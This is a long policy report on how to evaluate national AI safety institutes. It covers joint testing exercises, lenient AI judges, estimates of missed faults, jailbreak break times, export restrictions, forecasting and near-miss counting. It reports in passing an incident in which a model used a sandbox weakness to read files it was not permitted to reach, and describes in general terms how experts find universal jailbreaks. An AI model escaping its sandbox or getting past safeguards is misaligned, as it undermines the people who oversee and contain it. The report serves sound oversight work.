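In mathematics, the Singaporean institute first got a score 6.5 points below the American one, although both had shown the model the same worked examples. The institutes compared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. These differences caused the gap, not the model's ability. Under a proficiency scheme with a reference value of 96 and an acceptable spread of 2 points (both invented here), Singapore's first result would have scored (89.9 − 96) ÷ 2, or about −3, and its corrected result 0.1.

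The gap in the reading test had another cause. The American testers wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two institutes gave it only basic instructions. The institutes were measuring different things, so none of them made a mistake. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. But if a law had set a danger threshold of 80 on such a test, one institute would have flagged the model and two would have passed it.

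*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (NAAIMES, 2025) describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. NAAIMES is the current acronym for the institutes' network. The third exercise covered agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by institutes and government offices from nine members of the network.

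One part of this exercise compared human judges with two AI judges. Many testers now use AI judges because no one has time to read every transcript. The judges decided whether an agent had behaved safely when someone asked it to commit fraud or tried to make it leak private information. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans counted this as a failure, but an AI judge sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. An institute that relies on such a judge will miss some of the faults its tests expose.

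The humans weren't a perfect reference either, because they sometimes disagreed about whether a task was harmful at all. One such task was sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

In the other part of the exercise, testers had two models attempt 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. A search for error messages found signs of a broken test environment, such as missing files or a failed connection, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some, but not all, of these attempts would have failed anyway. The instructions for one task named a file that didn't exist, which alone caused four of its ten attempts to fail. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have underestimated the models. For an institute that tests for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it.

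Seah and colleagues found that most of the settings they varied, including the instructions and the available tools, had no significant effect on the success rate. The choice of tasks mattered far more. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce hardly helped, because the model that kept reaching the limit was mostly repeating failed approaches. Larger limits did matter in AISI's 2026 tests, so institutes can't assume that what they learn about limits from one model applies to every other.

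In these exercises, the institutes shared their code and discussed their results as they went along because they wanted to improve their methods. There was also no known correct answer. For both reasons, the exercises were not proficiency tests. The results show how much the choices of competent testers can change a score, but not which institute is best at finding dangers.

The network has since agreed on some common rules. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guidance on best practice, recommends always scoring different models' answers by the same criteria, but allows the instructions to vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, which would have exposed the lenient AI judges. It doesn't cover tests of agents or attempts to break a model's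 safeguards, which are the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will address tests of agents next.

Most of what a proper proficiency test for institutes would need already exists. An organiser could send every member of the network the same ten models, some with planted faults and some clean, with the same deadline. Because governments may fear an embarrassing result, the organiser could identify institutes by code number and tell each only its own. It could then publish the spread of scores, which would show the public whether institutes in general can do this work.

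### Estimating what everyone missed

Two teams that examine the same model can estimate how many faults they both missed, even if nobody planted any. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Say the first team finds 12 faults. The second finds 10, including 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of all faults. If its 10 faults are half of the total, there are about 20. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they have probably missed about 4.

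The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If the teams had found 5 faults in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 24 faults in total and 7 missed, and with 7 in common it would be about 17 in total and 2 missed. The teams must also agree on what counts as the same fault, because treating two similar jailbreaks as one or as two changes the overlap.

A more serious problem arises when the teams use similar methods. The calculation assumes that a fault the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other fault. That is false if both rely on the same automated tool, because both teams will find the faults it detects and miss the ones it can't.

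Suppose a model has 40 faults, half of them obvious and half subtle. Each team finds 80% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, which makes 18 faults per team. On average, they will have about 13 in common. The formula gives 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25 faults, and the teams have found 23 between them. They would conclude they had missed about 2 when they had missed 17.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks mainly for biological risks and the other for cyber risks, they will find few of the same faults, even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. Ideally, the two teams should cover the same risks by different methods. AuditBench gives some idea of how much results can vary with the method. When its agent could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but concern for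 animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60.

Planted faults can show whether the overlap estimate is safe to use. In the example with 40 faults, an organiser could plant ten subtle faults before the teams begin. Each team would probably find only one. The organiser would then know that the estimate of 2 missed faults was far too low, and that both teams needed a better way to find subtle ones.

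## Which outcomes can be observed before serious harm occurs?

Testers who find nine in ten planted faults still protect nobody if the real faults stay in the models people use. Outcome indicators measure whether the work has real-world effects, and some of them change long before a disaster. For example, safeguards may become harder to break, developers or governments may alter a release, forecasts may come true, and near misses may become more or less common. Any of these can happen for reasons unrelated to the institute, so an assessor has to measure them and then work out what caused them.

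### How long it takes to break the safeguards

A high closure rate means the developer fixed the reported faults, but the model may still be easy to attack in other ways. The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak measures this more directly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives this time for two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the second.

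Some of that improvement may come from the choice of models. AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. In another comparison, an expert broke one company's recent model in 30 minutes and needed about ten times as long for another company's, so a gap between two models doesn't always show progress over time. The 10-minute result is also a special case, because the expert used a weakness that was already public, while the second model required a new attack.

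Break times also vary within a single model. AISI's experts needed five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of misuse. If an institute published only the biology figure, readers could assume that the other safeguards take 30 times longer to break than they do.

In 2026 AISI's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards weakened, because the seven-hour figure is for biology, which developers defend most heavily, while the six-hour figure is for cyberattacks. The testers' tools may also have improved, which would shorten the time needed to break the safeguards even if the safeguards stayed the same. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Blog*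 announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models.

Other results from 2026 are also hard to compare. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking its new models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That total is only a minimum for the time needed to find one, and it combines the work of many people.

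The research group FAR.AI instead measured the dollar cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold across four models tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Yet AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. Both results could be right, because AISI had extensive inside access and OpenAI had time to fix what AISI found before FAR.AI published.

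An institute could compare break times from year to year only if it kept the forbidden requests, the testers' access and the required success rate the same. It would also have to attack an old model again to correct for better tools. Suppose an expert broke last year's model in seven hours and this year's in six. A second expert, who has this year's tools but doesn't know last year's attack, now breaks an unchanged copy of the old model in two hours. The new safeguards are therefore about three times as strong as the old ones, even though the published break time fell. Several experts should try, because one may be lucky. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the old model and its filters.

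Even a reliable rise in break times wouldn't prove that the AI Security Institute (AISI) caused it. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of defence that companies added, such as new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to a greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Outside testers have an obvious role only in the work on jailbreaks. AISI also found that more capable models were hardly any better at resisting attacks, so safeguards don't seem to improve without deliberate work, and developers employ most of the people who do it.

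### Releases that change after a warning

A decision counts as changed when a developer or a government delays, restricts or alters a release because of a finding. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that AISI's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of a decision that changed because of it.

The American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were a very visible changed decision, but the finding behind them came from outside the national centre. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it came from a researcher at Amazon and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic released the models on 9 June and received the order on 12 June. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both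 models off for everyone.

CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on that decision, and according to Transformer, the centre was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that a developer, apparently OpenAI, announced on 26 June that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. So the government altered two major releases in one month, but neither is good evidence of CAISI's influence.

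Amazon's finding may not have caused the restrictions. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the way Anthropic reacted to the government's concerns. If so, the same finding might not have led to restrictions had the company responded differently. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a third explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. The government hasn't published the letter that ordered the restrictions, so outsiders can't check which reason it gave.

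CAISI may have had more influence on the end of the restrictions. Anthropic writes that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, reviewed the national security concerns. A memo showing that the reviewers relied on CAISI's tests would confirm this influence, but none is public.

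Developers could make such cases easier to judge by giving the institute a dated release plan before testing starts. The plan would state when the model comes out, who gets it and which safeguards it has. Anyone with access to the plan could then see what changed after the testers reported. An institute should be judged by the share of its serious findings that led to a change, not by the share of all releases that changed. If it tests ten models and finds a serious danger in two, and the developers delay both because of the findings, its rate is 100%, even though only 20% of the releases changed.

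### The cost of false alarms

An institute judged by how many decisions it changes gets credit for raising an alarm, whether or not the alarm was justified. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, also thought such information helps defenders far more than attackers. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the restrictions that kept users from Fable 5 for 19 days prevented very little harm.

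There was also a lasting drawback. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. Suppose users send 100,000 coding requests a day, 10 of them harmful. If the old filter stops 9 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it stops about 1,000 harmless requests a day. If the new filter stops all 10 harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, it stops about 2,000. The new filter would then block one more harmful request a day, along with about 1,000 more harmless ones.

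That may be worthwhile if the one request could have led to an attack on a hospital, especially since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which can still answer them. But it isn't worthwhile if Opus 4.8 would have given the attacker the same help. Institutes should publish the rate of false alarms next to the break time, because otherwise a developer could get an excellent break time by blocking nearly everything.

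Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is before anyone acts on it would also help. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are correct. The companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to, so an institute should at least check their scores.

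### Scoring an institute's forecasts

An institute that can predict when a danger will arrive gives governments time to prepare, and its predictions can prove right or wrong well before anyone is hurt. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how fast AI models are improving at cyberattack by estimating their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

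AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Three doublings would raise that to just over two hours, which would take 24 months at the slower of the two estimated rates and about 14 at the faster one. If the faster rate is correct, a government that planned for the slower one would have about ten months less than it expected.

It would be unfair to count AISI's estimates as failed forecasts, because AISI described the 8 months as an upper bound and wrote that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction". For the same reason, nobody can credit AISI with a successful forecast. The February estimate was internal, and AISI published it in May, after the new models had already exceeded it.

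A forecast that others could score would name the set of tasks, the required success rate, the limit on computing, a date, a range and a probability. The limit matters because a higher one can change how fast models appear to improve, and AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task in this measurement. The tasks must also be hard enough to test the forecast. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so nobody could use those tasks to check a forecast of a 30-hour time horizon.

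The simplest score for such a forecast is the error in doublings. If an institute predicts two hours and the result is eight, the forecast was two doublings too low. An assessor should also record whether each forecast was too high or too low, because forecasts that are usually too low leave governments unprepared, and ones that are usually too high raise false alarms. If the institute gives ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 out of 20 should contain the result, and if only 12 do, the institute is overconfident.

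For yes-or-no events, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. No model had solved "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two simulated networks, until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. An institute that had given a 30% chance of a model solving it would have scored (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50%. One bad score could be bad luck, so the average over a few dozen forecasts matters more. Even that average can mislead if one unexpectedly strong model worsens many scores at once.

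AISI deserves credit for its forecasts only if they are better than those people could make without it. By AISI's calculation, public results from METR imply that time horizons for software tasks double every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that time horizons for cyberattack tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, though it used a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If AISI's forecasts turned out no better than extending one of these trends, its private access to models would have added nothing to them. The forecasts should also be dated before AISI saw the models, since it is easy to predict the abilities of a model one has already tested.

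AISI checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. Leaving one out moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range was based on the models AISI already had, and the next two fell outside the trend.

### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. During outside testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for example, the model used a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it for transparency. In the testing incidents of summer 2026, agents went further and acted against real organisations.

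A rising count may mean more danger or only better reporting. In this invented example, reporting improves while the danger falls.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Near misses that occurred | 50 | 50 |
| Share that staff noticed and reported | 20% | 60% |
| Near misses reported | 10 | 30 |

The reported number tripled, although the true rate fell by half, from 5 per 1,000 runs to 2.5. A newspaper that saw only the bottom row would report that the rate had risen. The near-miss reporting that British ministers are considering would probably cause a similar jump in its first year.

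Outsiders can't see the second and third rows, but a reviewer can estimate them by rereading a random sample of runs and checking how many of the near misses staff had reported. This is slow, because at 2.5 near misses per 1,000 runs, the reviewer would have to reread about 4,000 runs to find ten. The mix of minor and serious events is a quicker clue. Staff tend to report serious events anyway, so better reporting mostly adds minor ones. If reports of serious events increase and reports of minor ones don't, the danger has probably grown.

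A low rate can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In 100 million responses, that could still be almost 10,000 events. Developers should publish both the rate and the number of events.

A change in the number of near misses is hard to credit to an institute because success can raise or lower the count. A good institute first uncovers more near misses and later, if developers learn from them, should make them rarer. An assessor would need to know whether the institute was trying to uncover near misses or reduce them that year.

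### Would the developers have made the fixes anyway?

Developers search for faults themselves, on a scale that no institute can match. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip for an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. A sceptic can reasonably say that these companies would have found and fixed the jailbreaks AISI found without its help.

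The objection is weaker than it looks because AISI still reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had not found with all that computing, or at least had not fixed. But OpenAI might have found them on its own a month later, in which case AISI's contribution was one month of protection. Nobody can rerun the release without AISI to find out, so an assessor has to rely on indirect evidence.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get but also the weakest, because a fix released two weeks after a report may have been in preparation for six months. Timing is much more convincing if the fix closely matches the finding. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 came within 18 days of the government's order and blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers described, so it is hard to believe the company would have built it then without their report. A general upgrade to the filters in the same period would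 have shown very little.

The useful documents are the developer's own records, which can show when it received a finding, whether its engineers could reproduce it, whether they already knew about it, and what they changed. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attacks, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and "report something back to us". Those replies would be much better evidence than a line of thanks in a system card, which a company might include to please a government.

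A developer could test directly whether its own staff would have found the faults anyway. Suppose the institute reports 20 faults before release, and the developer had already recorded 12 of them. A manager withholds the other 8 from the developer's testers for two weeks, and the testers find 3 unaided. The institute's clearest contribution is then the remaining 5. This test is safe only before release, because it leaves known faults unfixed while it runs.

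Untested models are the closest thing to a control group, but developers choose who tests their models. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and both developers credit AISI with findings. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far easier to break. This gap may not be due to AISI's testing, because companies that work closely with outside testers probably also spend more on safeguards. AISI has also tested Google's Gemini models, so Gemini isn't a clean example of an untested model.

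A comparison within one model avoids some of this. Suppose an institute tries to break a model's safeguards against cyberattack but not those against fraud. Over a year, the time needed to break the cyberattack safeguards rises from one hour to six, and the time for the fraud safeguards rises from one hour to two. The developer's general effort seems to have doubled both times, so the institute can claim credit for at most the remaining threefold increase. It can claim less if the developer already cared more about preventing cyberattack than fraud, which is likely.

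Random selection would remove that last doubt. An institute that can't test every model or risk in depth should always test the most dangerous ones. It could choose randomly among the rest and, a year later, compare the chosen ones with the others.

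## Can an institution score well without being able to do its job?

It can take years to show that an institute's work changed anything, so people who compare countries usually count what is quicker to check, such as laws, offices and published plans. A country can have paper compliance, meaning that it has all of these but can't do the work they are meant to support, such as finding a dangerous fault or stopping a release.

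### Why governments copy the form

The idea comes from research on government in developing countries. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for organisations that copy the structures of successful ones elsewhere and so hide the fact that they don't work. In the Solomon Islands, for example, a foreign assistance mission provided a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

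Copying a respected organisation abroad wins support because it can make an organisation look legitimate within months, while earning trust through results takes years and may never happen. Foreign donors encourage copying because laws passed and training sessions held look good in an annual report. A minister who sets up an AI safety institute on the British model is also harder to criticise, since critics would have to explain why something that works in London is wrong at home.

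The copy can then delay the growth of real ability. Nobody demands a skill that the country already seems to have, and staff whose organisation is praised for its form have little reason to try anything new. Pritchett and his co-authors also describe "premature load bearing", in which a government gives a new organisation more work than it can do. Suppose a government orders a new AI institute with 12 staff to test every frontier model in five risk areas. The staff can only run automated tests and file the results. On paper the institute covers all five areas, so the next budget funds a sixth area instead of people who can read the transcripts.

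When such an organisation fails, the usual remedies are a better policy, more training, more money or a separate project with its own staff. Each is reasonable, but none changes what the organisation gets rewarded for.

The evidence that copying causes the delay is weaker than the evidence that the delay exists. Pritchett and colleagues calculate how long weak states would need to catch up at their past pace. On one measure of government effectiveness, scaled so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years of independence. It had gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that pace would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest countries, the average across three such measures was 672 years. But war and poverty could cause equally slow progress without any copying.

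A before-and-after comparison from India is more convincing. Researchers who surveyed rural schools in 1996 found 48% of teachers absent. From 2001 the government spent more on buildings, hiring and teacher training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%, although an assessor who counted classrooms and training courses would have reported a success.

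Governments also copy institutions for different reasons. *Overcoming the Limits of Institutional Reform in Uganda* describes a country that has some of the best laws and procedures in Africa, but where officials don't carry out many of them. Yanguas (2017), in *Varieties of state-building in Africa*, agrees that Uganda adopted highly visible reforms to secure donors' money, but argues that Rwanda's government protected some of its reforms because it wanted them to work as proof that the state was impartial. So a copied institution may still be meant to work. Some things are also worth copying exactly. Pritchett and his co-authors give vaccines as an example, and the free testing software from Britain's AISI is probably another, as long as the institute that installs it has people who can tell when a test has gone wrong.

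### An index of 24 countries

In November, the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which attempts to compare how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. The countries include Britain, the United States, China, India and Ethiopia. The assessors used only public documents to grade each country on 22 indicators, from safety research to emergency response.

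For each indicator, the assessors answered between four and ten yes-or-no questions, 130 in all. The answers place the country in one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. A country's tier depends on which conditions it meets, not on how many. In the assessment, the top two tiers count as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements". Of the 24 countries, 16 reached these tiers on setting AI standards, but only 6 did on reporting incidents and near misses. The table shows what each tier requires.

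| Tier | Setting standards | Reporting incidents and near misses |
|---|---|---|
| S | National AI standards, full membership of the international committee on AI standards, a certification or testing scheme, recent updates, and a plan | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for sharing information, and a public record of a specific incident, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
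| A | National standards, committee membership, and any one of the other three | A channel, a legal duty, and a public record of a specific incident |
| B | National standards and any one of the other four | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement, or else both a public record and an official response |
| C | Any one of the five except recent updates | A public record or an official response |
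| D | Less than this | Less than this |
| Countries in S or A | 16 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

A country can reach tier A on standards without anyone using a standard. It could join the committee, publish a work plan and adopt an international standard word for word, which the criteria allow. A small team of officials could do all of this without examining an AI model.

Tier A on incidents is harder to reach because officials must have dealt with at least one real case since January 2024. Some of the gap between 16 and 6 may therefore come from the stricter criteria. A country with a good reporting law and no incidents yet would get only a B. The requirement is still modest, since a published record that officials received a report is enough to meet it.

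It is also possible that fewer than six of these countries collect reports of near misses. Tier A doesn't require coverage of near misses, and a country can reach tier S without it if officials have responded to an incident in a public database.

Other indicators have similar limits. One is whether a country has an AI safety institute, and the listed evidence is the government's founding documents. The American centre would get the same "yes" before and after it lost two directors and the White House told it to stop publishing. The indicator for control over releases, on which only 5 countries reached the top tiers, requires a government to have suspended or restricted an AI system at least once. The American order against Fable 5 would probably count, whether it prevented an attack or was a costly false alarm.

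An assessment of this kind can show that a law or an office exists and track when countries add new ones, but it can't show how fast or how well anyone works. It also can't prove that something is missing, because a "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched. Secretive governments will therefore score worse than open ones with the same arrangements, and the United States could get no credit for the testing framework it has kept unpublished. Health and aviation regulators have a longer record on whether such scores predict later performance.

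The assessors also had their own interests. China is one of the 24 countries, and the writing group includes staff of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Chinese AI companies such as Baidu and Tencent contributed, as did European researchers. But readers can use the published criteria to check the grades for bias, and the World Internet Conference doesn't combine the grades into an overall score or ranking.

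### What a missing part reveals

Checklists are still useful because a missing part can be much more informative than one that is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 countries could handle a serious AI incident well. An official channel for reporting incidents exists in 29 of those 30 countries and in 35 of the 70 that would handle an incident badly. Then 29 of the 64 countries with a channel would handle an incident well, compared with only 1 of the 36 without one.

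If we know nothing else about a country, the chance that it could cope is 30%. The chance is 45% (29 of 64) if it has a channel and 3% (1 of 36) if it doesn't. A channel is easy to set up, so having one is only weak evidence that a country could cope, but a country without one would struggle even if its officials were excellent.

The same reasoning applies to the real assessment. A government with skilled testers still can't suspend a dangerous system if it has no legal way to do so. A minister could reasonably use the index to find out what to build next, but shouldn't conclude from an A that the work is finished. Incident reporting is a good place to look, since only 6 of 24 countries reached the top tiers on it.

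### When a score becomes a target

A missing part is informative only as long as countries don't set one up in name only to improve their scores. Suppose the 36 countries without a channel all opened one because an index rewarded it. The chance that a country with a channel could cope would fall back to 30%, the rate for all countries, and the question would no longer distinguish countries that could cope from those that couldn't.

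The World Bank's Doing Business index had this problem on a large scale. It ranked up to 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, using measures such as the steps, days and fees needed to register one. Lawyers and other local experts answered questions about a standard imaginary firm in their country's largest business city, or in the two largest if the country had more than 100 million people.

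India's government aimed for the top 50 in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of its reforms were substantial, including a new bankruptcy law. But the ranking covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so faster building permits in those two cities could improve India's rank without helping builders anywhere else.

The index also measured what the rules required more than what happened to firms. In 2015 Pritchett and the economist Mary Hallward-Driemeier compared it with the World Bank's own surveys of businesses. They found that the official times for getting things like construction permits were a poor guide to how long firms said they had waited. Where governments enforce rules weakly, a firm's wait can depend on its connections.

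Eventually the people who calculated the scores came under pressure too. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021, after finding irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior leaders while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. China came 78th in the 2018 edition and would have come 85th without the changes. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the leaders involved, rejected the findings about her.

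No AI index has comparable influence yet, and the World Internet Conference's assessment is a less attractive target because it has no ranking. That could change if investors or aid donors began to use its tiers. A government could then seek an A on incident reporting by setting up an email address, passing a one-line duty to report, and publishing a note about one case.

### Scoring rules and results separately

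The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, guards against this by grading every country twice. It grades technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the necessary laws and powers, against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It then grades effectiveness, from "high" to "low", on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and punish money launderers. Experts, mostly from other countries, visit the country, interview officials and banks, and examine real cases.

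A country with an excellent law and no convictions can therefore get a top grade for the law and a bottom grade for the result. Milder cases are common. In 2022 the FATF reported that about three quarters of countries had satisfactory rules, up from about a third ten years earlier, but that many were still bad at using them. A single combined grade would have hidden much of the weak enforcement behind the better laws.

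Mozambique's public finance system also scored well despite weaknesses in practice. Under a framework that donors use, it scored higher than the system of any other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But Pritchett and his co-authors report that the measures of laws and procedures averaged a B, while those of practice averaged a C. Officials said the new system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

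An assessor could grade AI institutes in the same way. In each pair below, the right-hand column lists something an outsider could count or test.

| On paper | In practice |
|---|---|
| The institute has an agreement or a legal right to test models | It had each of the most capable models long enough to finish its tests |
| Developers must report incidents | Of the serious incidents that a reviewer finds in developers' logs, most reached the institute within the deadline |
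| The institute has published its testing methods | It finds most of the faults that someone else has planted |
| An authority can suspend a model | In an exercise, officials reach a decision and the developer carries it out within a day |

Assessors should never average the grades in the right-hand column with those in the left. An institute that scored 100% for its rules and 20% for its results would average 60%, which would look acceptable.

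### Surprise checks and open data

Institutions can also prepare for an inspection if they know when it will happen. An AI institute that expects a seeded-fault test in June can postpone other work and assign its best people to the test. If it found 18 of 20 planted faults in June but only 9 of 20 similar ones in a surprise test in October, the October result would be a better estimate of how well it normally performs.

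Surprise checks can be simple. With a senior official's permission, an overseer could send a realistic practice report to the incident channel on a Friday evening and count the hours until someone with the authority to act reads it. An email address that nobody monitors would fail this test, even though it would count as having a channel. Drills take staff away from work on real models, so a few a year are probably enough. The overseer must also be able to stop a drill quickly if a real emergency begins.

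Publishing the underlying data lets other people correct a score. When Chile fell in the Doing Business ranking, researchers at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, recalculated its position from the Bank's published figures and showed that much of the fall came from changes in the method rather than in Chile. The AI index has 3,120 answers, one for each country and question (24 × 130), and the assessors recorded a document, a date and a web link for each. The report presents the resulting tiers. If the assessors also released the answers, a reader who thinks near misses are essential could make them a condition of tier A and regrade the countries.

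An institute that must keep its tests secret could still publish how many faults there were to find, how many it found, and how long it took.

### Who should assess the institutes?

Private auditors might one day answer to an "auditor of auditors", but government institutes would need a different assessor. Four kinds of assessor already exist or could easily be set up, and they have different strengths.

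| Assessor | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Legal access to government records, but not to developers' models | Strong on money and management, weak on AI testing | High, because it reports to the legislature |
| Inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American department | Close access to the department's records and staff | Similar, with more knowledge of the department | Fairly high, because it reports to Congress as well as the department's head, but the president can dismiss the inspector |
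| Parliamentary committee | Can question ministers and officials in public, but may not see secret material | Depends on its advisers and witnesses | Independent of the institute, but members have party interests |
| Peer review by other countries' institutes | Whatever the host allows | Highest, because the reviewers test models themselves | Mixed, because reviewers may go easy on a partner that will later review them |

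A recent review of another NIST programme shows that an inspector general can be useful without specialist testers. NIST runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, which security staff use to decide what to fix first. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* reports that the backlog of unprocessed entries grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes the backlog to a lack of planning and decisive action. It also found that NIST and another agency were duplicating each other's work. NIST agreed with its six recommendations.

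This kind of review would suit an AI institute's process indicators, such as untested models or unanswered reports. But this one came more than two years after the backlog began, which would be far too slow for AI. The published findings also concern how quickly and efficiently NIST processed entries, not whether its analysts described vulnerabilities correctly. Similarly, checking whether an AI institute finds faults takes people who know how to plant them.

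None of the four kinds of assessor appears to have tested an AI institute's ability to find faults. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), dated March, lists 23 projects, two of them at NIST and none on CAISI. The plan doesn't rule out a CAISI review, because the office adds projects during the year and the list also omits the vulnerability database review. One of the 23 projects examines whether a laboratory that tests emergency communications equipment operates effectively, so reviewing a test laboratory wouldn't be unusual for the office.

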